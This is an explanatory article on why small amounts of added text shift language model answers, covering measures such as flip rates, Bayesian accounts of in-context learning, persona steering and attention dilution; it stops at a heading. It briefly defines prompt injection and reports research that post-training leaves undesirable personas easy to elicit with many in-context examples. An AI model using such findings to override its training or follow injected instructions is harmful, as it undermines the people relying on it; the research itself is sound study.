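# Why small amounts of context text still influence capable language models

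## What a small context effect is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. The model's context is all the text it is given, which may include a question, a pasted document, an earlier conversation and instructions from the company that runs it. Adding a few words to the context can change the model's answer, even when those words give no good reason to change it.

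A model asked what colour a ripe banana is answers "Yellow". If the prompt also says "answer in French", the answer becomes "Jaune". Those three words change the whole output, as they should. If the prompt instead has "The library closes at six" before the question, the model should still answer "Yellow", with the same probability as for the question alone, and any change is an error.

Sensitivity to context is not in itself a fault, because how much a model should rely on context depends on the task. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reader who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece. The model should stay close to the article when summarizing its argument, but draw on what it learned in training when criticizing it, because the article may confidently make misleading claims. In the paper's own test, the context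 is "Paris is in England" and the question is where Paris is. The right answer is England if the model is told to follow the context and France if it is told to ignore it.

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) distinguishes two abilities. Controllability is following relevant context even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and robustness is ignoring context that is irrelevant to the question. A model could do well at one and badly at the other, so a single figure for "context sensitivity" would be of little use.

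### From text to probabilities

Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Common words usually make one token, while rare or invented ones break into several. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

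p(token) = e^logit(token) / sum of e^logit over all tokens

Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one token's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's is multiplied by about 2.72.

Teaching materials from Stanford University describe generation as a loop. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from everything before it, draws one, and repeats with that token included. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at zero the model takes the most probable token, at least in theory, and above zero it makes a weighted random choice. Because each chosen token joins the context, a change in one early token can alter everything after it.

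A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard. Experiments on how effects change with model size often use base models, because whole families of them are public, while experiments on commercial products mostly have to use post-trained models. This difference alone makes their results hard to compare.

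### Small in what sense, capable in what sense

An added text can be small because it has few tokens. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, asked the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to complete a sentence about which continent Greece is on. Without added text, the model confidently gave the right continent, but putting the single word "Asia" in front was enough to distract it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used as few as ten tokens of invented words made from random letters. At about two characters per token, that is only three or four words.

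A text can also be small as a share of a long context. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) put graduate-level science questions, about 270 tokens each, at the end of conversations of up to 64,000 tokens. At that length, the question is about 0.4% of the text and the only part that matters. In one set-up, the task instructions appeared only at the top, before a long run of questions on subjects such as history and law. In another, they were repeated just before the final question. At the full length, repeating this short passage there more than tripled Gemini Flash's score, from 12.8% to 43.8%. The lower score is worse than guessing among four options, and the instructions covered the answer format, so much of the loss probably came from unusable replies rather than wrong answers to the science questions.

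A context can also be small in the sense that it contains little relevant information, however long it is. The default context in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is 10,000 tokens of invented words, which is far longer than the questions but irrelevant to all of them. By contrast, "Answer in French" is only a few tokens long but determines the language of the answer. A model's response should depend on the information in the context, but it may also depend on the context's length and position.

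The relevance of context can be hard to judge. Niu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the opening "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its leading continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia before it, the model switched to "Spanish". The added sentence is irrelevant by a strict definition, since it contains no fact about Argentina, but it showed what kind of answer was expected.

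"More capable" is just as ambiguous. It may mean having more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of one family, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Such comparisons help isolate the effect of size because little else varies, but the models are far smaller and older than any now in commercial use. "More capable" may also mean a newer generation, where size, data and training methods can all change at once and the developer may disclose none of them. Or it may mean more reasoning effort, where the same model writes more intermediate text before it answers.

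These need not change together. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues measured 81.2% accuracy for GPT-5.4 and 80.2% for its successor GPT-5.5 without reasoning, so the newer generation was no better. With low reasoning effort, the older model scored 87.9% and the newer one 89.2%. Someone who asks whether capable models resist stray text could get three different answers from these two models. Below, "scale" means only the number of parameters.

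### Measuring the effect

The most direct measure is the logit shift. For a token t, Kukreja and colleagues write it as

shift(t) = logit of t with the context − logit of t without it

Suppose the prompt "The capital of Germany is" follows the false claim that the capital is Munich, and the claim raises the logit of "Munich" by 3 and lowers that of "Berlin" by 1. Munich has gained 4 on Berlin, but if Berlin led by 6 beforehand, it still leads by 2 and the model's most probable answer hasn't changed. The shift of a single token is therefore a poor guide to the model's answer, which is why Kukreja and colleagues also report the difference between the shift of the correct token and that of the distractor. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the change in log probability, which is close to the logit shift but not identical, because a token's probability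 can fall just because the logits of other tokens rose.

Logit shifts pick up influence that never reaches the output. The change in average accuracy has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss changes that do reach the output. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. With an irrelevant sentence added, 10 of its wrong answers become right and 10 of its right answers become wrong. Accuracy is 60% before and 60% after, though 20 answers moved. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the two quantities in a formula:

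new accuracy = old accuracy + V(2f − 1)/N

Here N is the number of questions, V is the number that changed between right and wrong, and f is the fraction of those changes that were gains. With V = 20 and f = 0.5, the last term is zero. With 14 gains and 6 losses, it would be 8 points, even though V is still 20.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found such cancelling throughout their tests of compressed models, which store their parameters with fewer bits. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original while as many as 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Gains roughly offset losses even though most models in such tests have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer on a four-option question can change to another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers tending to have a smaller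 lead over the alternatives, which makes them easier to change. In one compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The same argument should usually apply to added irrelevant text, because it requires only a disturbance that does not favour the right answer.

The third measure is therefore the share of individual answers that flip, though papers define a flip differently. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong. Including moves from one wrong option to another would have added 20–40% to their totals. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), which reorders the options of multiple-choice questions without adding a word, counts any change in the chosen option. *Are You Sure?* (2023), which challenges a model's first answer, reports separate flip rates for answers that began right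 and answers that began wrong. Under any of these definitions, the share of all answers that flip is at least as large as the change in accuracy and can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues also define formal measures of instability, which average the movement on each question over many samples.

Whether a larger model appears steadier than a smaller one can depend on the measure. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French questions or added typing errors. At the heavier setting, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 1.3 points of accuracy and the 32-billion version lost only 0.7. But the average negative log probability of the correct answer, which is higher when a model gives that answer less probability, rose by 0.018 for the smaller model and 0.023 for the larger.

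Attack success rate measures how often deliberate attempts to influence a model work. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material that the model should only read, and the rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows that instruction. Unlike a flip rate, it counts only movement towards one chosen target. *VisualTrust* (2026), which tests models on videos with false claims shown on screen, uses a similar measure. Among the questions that a model answers correctly without the claim, it counts the share for which the model switches to the wrong answer the claim suggests. This restriction excludes mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

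All of these measures need a control, because answers also vary when no text is added. One cause is random sampling at temperatures above zero, but answers can vary even at temperature zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Reproducibility* that graphics chips round their numbers, the rounding depends on the order of operations, and the order depends on which other prompts the chip is processing at the time. Counting flipped answers from single runs would wrongly attribute this variation to the added text. Zhang and colleagues instead sampled every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, then simulated how much change chance alone would produce. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the average change per question was 4.6 points, of which chance accounted for 2.2.

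### Why the same push matters most near 50/50

Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, and log odds are the logarithm of that. When only two answers are in play, the log odds of one equal its logit minus the other's, so a context that moves logits moves log odds by the same amount. What this does to the probability depends on the starting point. Here is the effect of lowering the log odds of an answer by 1:

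| Probability before | Log odds before | Probability after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 99.7% | −0.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 97.3% | −1.7 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 76.8% | −13.2 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 35.6% | −24.4 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 26.9% | −23.1 |

For a small shift in log-odds, the change in probability is roughly the shift multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. That factor is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so the same shift changes the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. The shift is also enough to take the lead from the answer that started at 60%, but not from the one that started at 90%.

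Niu and colleagues found that words appearing in the context often became 10 to 100 times more probable, but from starting probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. A hundredfold rise from one in 100,000 brings a word to only 0.1%, so the model will still almost never produce it. The same shift in log odds would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 99%.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that the top answer can flip only if its lead is no larger than the shift in its own logit plus the largest shift among its rivals. The proof is for image classifiers but assumes nothing about how they work. For example, if the top answer's logit is 2 ahead and no logit shifts by as much as 1, the top answer stays the same.

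Experiments agree that answers flip most often when the model's top two options start close together. In all six models Yu and colleagues tested, right answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of cases where that gap was smallest. Ok and colleagues found a similar pattern across 41 models and 12 benchmarks. Given one question that flips and one that does not, the gap identifies the flipping one about 85% of the time in the median case. The rounding noise that Fu and colleagues measured was also considerable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. In long conversations tested by Hankache and colleagues, GPT-4o's score fell from 52.4% to 45.3% with the first 4,000 tokens of unrelated chat, then hardly changed up to 64,000. They guess that the answers with narrow leads may have flipped early, leaving only those with wide leads.

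The shape of the curve only partly explains why irrelevant text has more effect on uncertain questions. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty by how often a model's repeated answers to a question disagreed on correctness, and compared it with how far irrelevant text moved the result. The correlation was a modest 0.21, and it was the same when they measured movement in log odds, where it should have disappeared if the curve were the only cause. When they simulated the same small push on every question, the correlation was close to zero. Uncertain questions therefore seem to receive larger pushes as well as being easier to move. The model's uncertainty gave almost no indication of which direction the result would move.

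## How a few words can outweigh what a model learned in training

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the context, without changing their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and it also lets a model pick up a tone, format or persona from text that nobody meant as an example. One explanation treats it as Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence. If that is roughly right, a short passage can shift the odds of an answer because the passage is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing.

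### Evidence about the kind of text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that the parts of a document are related. A biography that opens with a name and a nationality, for example, will probably go on to an occupation. In their model of training data, each document has a latent concept, a hidden variable that determines which words tend to follow which. A language model that infers the concept from the opening sentences will predict the rest better, so training for prediction favours this ability. In one of their examples, a prompt has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The last line alone could continue in many ways, but after the other two, the early model GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

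Written as a formula, the prediction is an average over concepts:

p(next word | context) = sum over concepts of p(next word | concept, context) × p(concept | context)

The examples act mainly through the last factor. When only two concepts are in play, A and B, and the examples are independent of each other given the concept, Bayes' theorem gives

log odds of A = log prior odds of A + sum over examples of log [p(example | A) / p(example | B)]

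The prior is how probable A was before the examples. Each example then adds the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under A than under B. With natural logarithms the unit is called the nat. Suppose A starts with odds of 1 to 10,000, which puts it 9.2 nats behind, and every example is 7.4 times as probable under A, which is worth 2 nats. Then five examples are enough to put A ahead:

| Examples | Log odds of A | Probability of A |
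|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 2 | −5.2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 4 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 94% |

The fifth example is worth no more than the first, but it arrives near even odds, where the same shift changes the probability most.

A single word could have the same effect as all five. If its probability is 1 in 10 under A and 1 in 100,000 under B, it adds 9.2 nats of evidence for A, which cancels the whole disadvantage. The sentence about Russian that made Llama 3.1 name a language for Argentina, instead of "love" or "football", probably worked this way, since it is far more likely to appear in a text that lists the languages of countries than in one about national passions.

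Prompts made of examples don't read like ordinary text, which complicates the theory. In ordinary prose, "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", and such joins between examples can distort the comparison between concepts. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer still converges to the best one as examples accumulate, as long as the evidence inside each example exceeds the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they provide more evidence per join. The proof assumes a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, so they also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. These models learned in context, but failed to do so when the training text came from only one concept or when the prompt used a concept that was absent from training.

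Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that the probability of the prompt under any wrong concept, divided by its probability under the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the concepts, which is the average evidence, in nats, that an example from the right concept provides against a wrong one. The table uses the same arithmetic, with each example dividing the odds against A by 7.4. The proof requires that the concepts be far enough apart and that no concept have a negligible prior. The guarantee holds even if the labels in the examples are randomly flipped, because the inputs already identify the task.

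Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is mostly a matter of identifying a task the model already knows. This helps explain why short texts can have a large effect. A few words could hardly teach a model French, but they can easily indicate that French comes next. They outweigh the model's prior expectation about what comes next, but both that expectation and the model's knowledge of how to continue in French come from training.

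### A test with grammar

*Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022) tests this idea well, although its purpose was different. The experiment used pairs of nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The experiment measured how the pass rate changed when up to 1,000 tokens of other text preceded each sentence, using GPT-2 and five OPT models that ranged from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

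Adding correct sentences that tested the same grammatical rule raised accuracy by up to 20 points. Accuracy fell far below chance when the added sentences all broke that rule. In the largest model, it dropped by more than 70 points once the context passed 700 tokens, so the model usually picked the ungrammatical sentence. Sentences that broke a variety of other rules lowered the same model's accuracy by at most about 20 points. Passages from Wikipedia had no significant effect at any length.

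A Bayesian account predicts roughly this pattern. Many sentences with the same mistake are strong evidence for a text that contains that mistake, mixed mistakes are weaker evidence, and an encyclopedia article favors neither sentence in the pair. Word repetition does not explain the results well, because vocabulary overlap between the context and the test sentence correlated only weakly with accuracy. The Wikipedia result is an average, so it may hide individual judgements that flipped.

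### A law for the number of examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the theory into a curve that can be fitted to data. Let ρ be the prior of a task and P the probability that the task gives to one example. After n examples of the same kind, Bayes' theorem gives each task a weight proportional to ρPⁿ. The probability of the next example is the average of P over tasks, using those weights:

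p(next example | n examples) = sum of ρP^(n+1) / sum of ρPⁿ

Both sums run over all the tasks the model might be doing. To fit real models, Arora and colleagues group the tasks into the right one (+) and the rest (−), and multiply n by a coefficient K:

p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

K measures how efficiently the model uses examples. The derivation assumes one full update per example, but real examples have many tokens and differ in how informative they are, so one example may count for more or less than one update.

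When ρ⁺ = 0.01, P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.2 and K = 1, the probability of the next example is 0.21 with no examples, 0.28 after two, 0.63 after four and 0.79 after six. It can never exceed P⁺. The prior ρ⁺ determines how late the probability rises, and K and the gap between P⁺ and P⁻ determine how steeply it rises.

On small models trained from scratch on artificial text, the law predicted a whole curve from its first 5% more accurately than three non-Bayesian formulas. Its average error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the next best, a power law. On seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, it fitted about as well as the others, and most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, but their law has the advantage that its terms can be interpreted.

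### What post-training changes

In these terms, post-training to suppress a behaviour might lower the behaviour's prior, or it might damage the model's knowledge of how the behaviour goes. In the example above, a prior ten times smaller delays the curve by fewer than two examples, because each example multiplies the odds by four. The ceiling stays at 0.8. Damaging the model's knowledge would lower P⁺, which would also lower the ceiling.

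Arora and colleagues first studied this in models of up to 114 million parameters that had learned five artificial tasks equally well. They then fine-tuned the models on one of the five. Past a certain amount of this fine-tuning, the prior moved abruptly to the favoured task, while moderate amounts left the models' knowledge of the other tasks largely intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this shift. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, instead changed the models' knowledge of all the tasks, including the favoured one, and with enough of it every formula fitted worse.

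They also compared the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on tests that included questionnaires about undesirable personas. The post-trained version had lower priors for the unwanted behaviours. With enough examples in context, though, the fitted probability of the behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. Post-training made the behaviour less likely by default without making it much harder to pick up from context.

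This evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the conclusion rests on fitted parameters, not on an examination of the network's internals. Arora and colleagues suggest that post-training may have left task knowledge unchanged because developers used so little computation on it compared with the original training. If so, heavier post-training could change task knowledge too, and the artificial experiments with preference optimization show that some methods change more than the prior.

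### Thresholds

Because evidence adds up in log odds, behaviour can stay almost constant for several examples and then change quickly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a law that describes such changes:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples in the context, and b is the log prior odds of the behaviour. The coefficient γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The term a·m describes activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity to push it towards a behaviour. The strength of the push is m, and the model's sensitivity to it is a. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the context contains, so in effect it changes the prior.

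With no steering, take b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.4. At N = 5 the evidence is worth 3.9 nats, the log odds are −2.1 and the probability of the behaviour is about 0.11. At N = 10 it is 0.49, and at N = 20 it is 0.95. Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In this example N* is about 10. Steering that adds 2 nats lowers it to about 5, and steering that removes 2 nats raises it to about 16. A fairly small change in the starting point can therefore determine whether ten examples in context have almost no effect or almost complete control.

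Bigelow and colleagues tested the law on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas that the model rarely adopts by default, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. They filled the context with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as the persona would, and measured the probability that the model's next answer matched the persona. The law's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98. The correlations were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

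That figure shows that the curve has the right shape, but not that anyone could predict the crossover for a new persona without first measuring the model on it. The researchers fitted the four parameters to each persona's own data, and most of the strengths they tested were only 0.1 apart, so a strength left out of the fit usually had close neighbours in it. The law also fits behaviour averaged over 100 different contexts better than behaviour in a single context. It stops holding when steering is too strong, at which point answers drift towards chance. Most of the tests used two possible answers, though a sentiment task with three labels gave r = 0.96.

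Under the simplest Bayesian model, evidence from independent examples would grow in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues instead raise N to a power below 1, because earlier studies had found that language models respond this way. With α = 0.4, the first ten examples add 6.0 nats of evidence and the next ten add only 3.1. Giving later examples less weight may be sensible if examples in real documents tend to repeat the same information, but the exponent is fitted rather than derived from the structure of the texts.

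Abrupt changes also appear without personas. In an earlier study, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sequences of coin flips that followed a simple repeating pattern and asked whether a random process had produced them. As the sequence grew, the model moved sharply from high confidence in "random" to high confidence in "non-random". In Bayesian terms, a fair coin gives each flip a probability of one half, while a fixed pattern gives the correct flip a probability of one, so every flip that fits adds 0.69 nats of evidence for the pattern. A pattern with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 would become more likely than the fair coin at the fourteenth flip.

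The 2023 study interprets the sharpness as a sign of model selection, in which the model uses only the most probable explanation, rather than model averaging, in which it weighs all of them. But sharpness alone isn't enough to tell the two apart, because the later persona law also produces steep curves just by weighing two concepts.

### The martingale objection

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that the Bayesian account fails a basic test. It concerns data whose order is irrelevant, such as flips of one coin. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips, 15 of them heads, and gives heads a probability of 30% on the next flip. Now let the model generate 25 more flips itself, ask again, and average the answer over many such runs. The average should still be 30%, because the model has received no new information. Statisticians call this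 the martingale property:

p(result at flip n + 1 | first n flips) = p(result at flip n + k | first n flips), for every k

If the average drifts, the model is using its own output as evidence about the coin. The average must stay constant in any Bayesian system that ignores the order of the data, so a clear drift rules out that kind of Bayesian inference.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models mostly passed when they saw 50 coin flips and generated 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models failed more often when they generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly failed on invented patient records written in words. As data accumulated, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations.

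Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This seems right if it means that the models don't perform exact Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues had already seen a related failure in their artificial setting, where reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. But small errors compound over a long run of generated data. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, which is one reason Falck and colleagues concentrated on fairly short runs. A model could fail their test and still respond to a handful of examples much as a Bayesian would.

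*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on ordinary questions, found a milder problem. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers left in the context. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it. The early drift is still a small context effect, because the model's own single-letter answers contain no new information about the question, yet a few of them change what it answers next.

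Given this objection, the Bayesian account works only as an approximation of how models respond, on average, to a modest number of consistent examples. It is much less reliable for predicting how models respond to their own output or to the order of the material.

### Gradient descent as a rival account

Another explanation is that a language model can learn from its context by the same method usually used to train it. That method, gradient descent, measures the error on some examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Wies and colleagues note that several research groups have shown that attention layers can carry out gradient descent on the examples in the context. The model's parameters stay fixed, but its internal activity holds a temporary solution that improves as the input passes through the layers.

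On this account, the model learns something new from the context, whereas on the Bayesian account it uses the context to select among things it has already learned. The difference should show on tasks that were absent from training. The small models in Xie and colleagues' study failed on such tasks, as the Bayesian account predicts. But Wies and colleagues cite evidence that large models can learn some new tasks in context, and they leave open whether their theory can be extended to those cases.

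The gradient-descent account shows only what attention layers could compute. Wies and colleagues object that it does not explain why training on natural text would lead a network to the particular settings this computation requires. The account also fits poorly with the abrupt switches in the coin-flip study, at least in the versions that treat in-context learning as linear regression, because those versions predict that error falls steadily with each example.

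The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts can overlap, however. In linear regression with normally distributed noise and a normally distributed prior, the best Bayesian estimate also minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients, and gradient descent on that sum reaches the same estimate. The Bayesian account then describes what the model computes and the gradient descent account describes how, so researchers could not distinguish the two from curves of the model's behaviour alone.

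### What the account predicts about larger models

The Bayesian formula has no term for the number of parameters. Larger models might have sharper likelihoods, so they distinguish better between kinds of text and each example would provide more nats of evidence. They might also have firmer knowledge, which gives an unlikely answer a larger initial disadvantage. The number of examples needed is roughly that initial disadvantage divided by the evidence per example, and scale could raise both. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that training on many tasks fixes the balance between prior and evidence implicitly, with no setting for developers to control it. Wies and colleagues list the connection between model size and the efficiency of in-context learning as an open question.

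Even if a larger model's bigger initial deficit and bigger gain per example cancel at the point of even odds, they would not cancel elsewhere. Suppose the new behaviour starts 6 nats behind the trained one in a small model and gains 1.5 nats per example, while in a larger model it starts 12 nats behind and gains 3. Both models reach even odds after four examples. After three, the probability of the new behaviour is 18% in the small model and only 5% in the large one. After five, the figures are 82% and 95%. A comparison at a single context length could therefore suggest either that larger models are less influenced by context or that they are more influenced by it.

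Experiments so far mostly show that larger models respond more to consistent examples. Llama 3.1 70B began to match a persona after only a few examples, while the 8B version often needed more. Xie and colleagues found that in-context accuracy rose from 81% to 85% when they increased a small model from 12 to 16 layers, even though both versions predicted text from their training distribution equally well. Their result is weak evidence because the margins of error overlap and the gain disappeared in a version of the task where both models were already above 98%. An older type of network with a quarter of the parameters also scored higher than both, at 96%.

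The grammar experiment suggests that firmer knowledge does not always protect a model from the influence of context. Sinha and colleagues found that consistently ungrammatical contexts hurt the largest model most, although the benefit of grammatical contexts did not grow with model size. One possible reason is that a model with a better command of grammar assigns a lower probability to mistakes in ordinary prose, so each mistake is stronger evidence that the text is of a different kind. If half the sentences in an error-filled text contain a mistake, and a weak model predicts one in 20 sentences of normal text, each mistake provides 2.3 nats of evidence that the text is error-filled. For a strong model that predicts one in 1,000, each mistake provides 6.2 nats.

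In all these experiments, the context contained many consistent examples of a pattern the models had already learned in training. A single false statement about a well-known fact is a harder case, because the model's answer then depends on how likely the fact is to be different and how likely the text is to be unreliable. Meaningless filler is even harder for the Bayesian account to explain, since it can change the answer despite carrying no evidence about it.

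## How attention carries a short passage to the answer

The Bayesian account describes how a model's answers respond to evidence, but not how the network produces that response. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token has its own vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. Attention is the only step that moves information between these vectors, so an added sentence can affect the answer only through attention.

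### Weight follows match, not length

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones by two other matrices, which gives each of them a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what kind of information is useful at this point, a key encodes what kind a token has, and a value is the information itself. The rest of the calculation, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set it out, has three steps:

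1. The head multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each token a score.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1.
3. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to the current token's vector, and later layers work with the sum. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it runs 1,024 attention heads for each token.

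The length of a passage appears nowhere in this calculation. Suppose one token scores s higher than n others, which all have the same score. Then

weight = e^s / (e^s + n)

| Score advantage s | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 8 | 97% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 94% | 14% |

If one token's attention score is 12 higher than the score of each of 10,000 others, it gets 94% of the head's attention weight and the others share the remaining 6%. Its weight reaches one half when its advantage equals the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens, which is 9.2 for 10,000 tokens. Bayes' theorem combines a prior with evidence using the same arithmetic.

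The size of these advantages varies a lot between heads. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured each head's spread, which is its highest score minus its lowest. The average was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. A head with a spread of 5.7 cannot give any one of 4,000 tokens more than about 7% of its weight. But the largest spreads in the two models were 14.8 and 32.7, and 14.8 is enough for a single token to get over 99%. A typical head therefore mixes many tokens, while a few heads can pick out one. *SSA* (2025), which proposes a replacement for softmax, treats this concentration as a defect, because attention can collapse onto one token whether or not that token is relevant to the task.

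### Dilution in long contexts

Each row of the table also shows a tendency in the other direction, since the same advantage is worth less weight as the context grows. Veličković and colleagues prove that softmax makes this unavoidable. If a head's scores always lie between m and M, the top of the fraction is at most e^M for any token and the bottom is at least n times e^m, so

weight ≤ e^(M − m) / n

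A transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded attention scores, so every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by 8, no token can get more than 1% of the weight once the context passes about 300,000 tokens. Veličković and colleagues also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its weights became more uniform as the sets grew.

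A head can avoid this if its scores grow with the context. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the score advantage a token needs to keep a fixed share of the attention weight grows with the logarithm of the context length, so doubling the context requires only 0.69 more. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested the same idea on tables of cards by dividing all the scores by a temperature, where a lower temperature widens the gaps between scores. A temperature tuned for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above. A temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew worked at every size up to 364 cards.

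Competitors with lower scores matter less, however. A thousand tokens that score 5 below the others add only about as much to the bottom of the fraction as seven of those others. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) uses this to explain why earlier analyses disagreed about how fast scores must grow. The required rate depends on how many competitors score close to the top.

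Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a language model. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the one document in its context that answers a question, where many of the other documents closely resembled the right one. The model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the total output shrank by only about a third, so nearly all the information the layer passed on came from the wrong documents. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at 10,000 to roughly 17%. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no training on this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over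 the same range.

Long contexts don't necessarily protect a model from stray sentences, because the extra tokens dilute attention to the user's instruction just as much. The ratio between the attention weights of any two tokens is e raised to the difference in their scores, however many other tokens there are. Neutral padding therefore leaves a stray sentence as strong relative to the instruction as before, as long as the padding doesn't change those scores.

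### Induction heads

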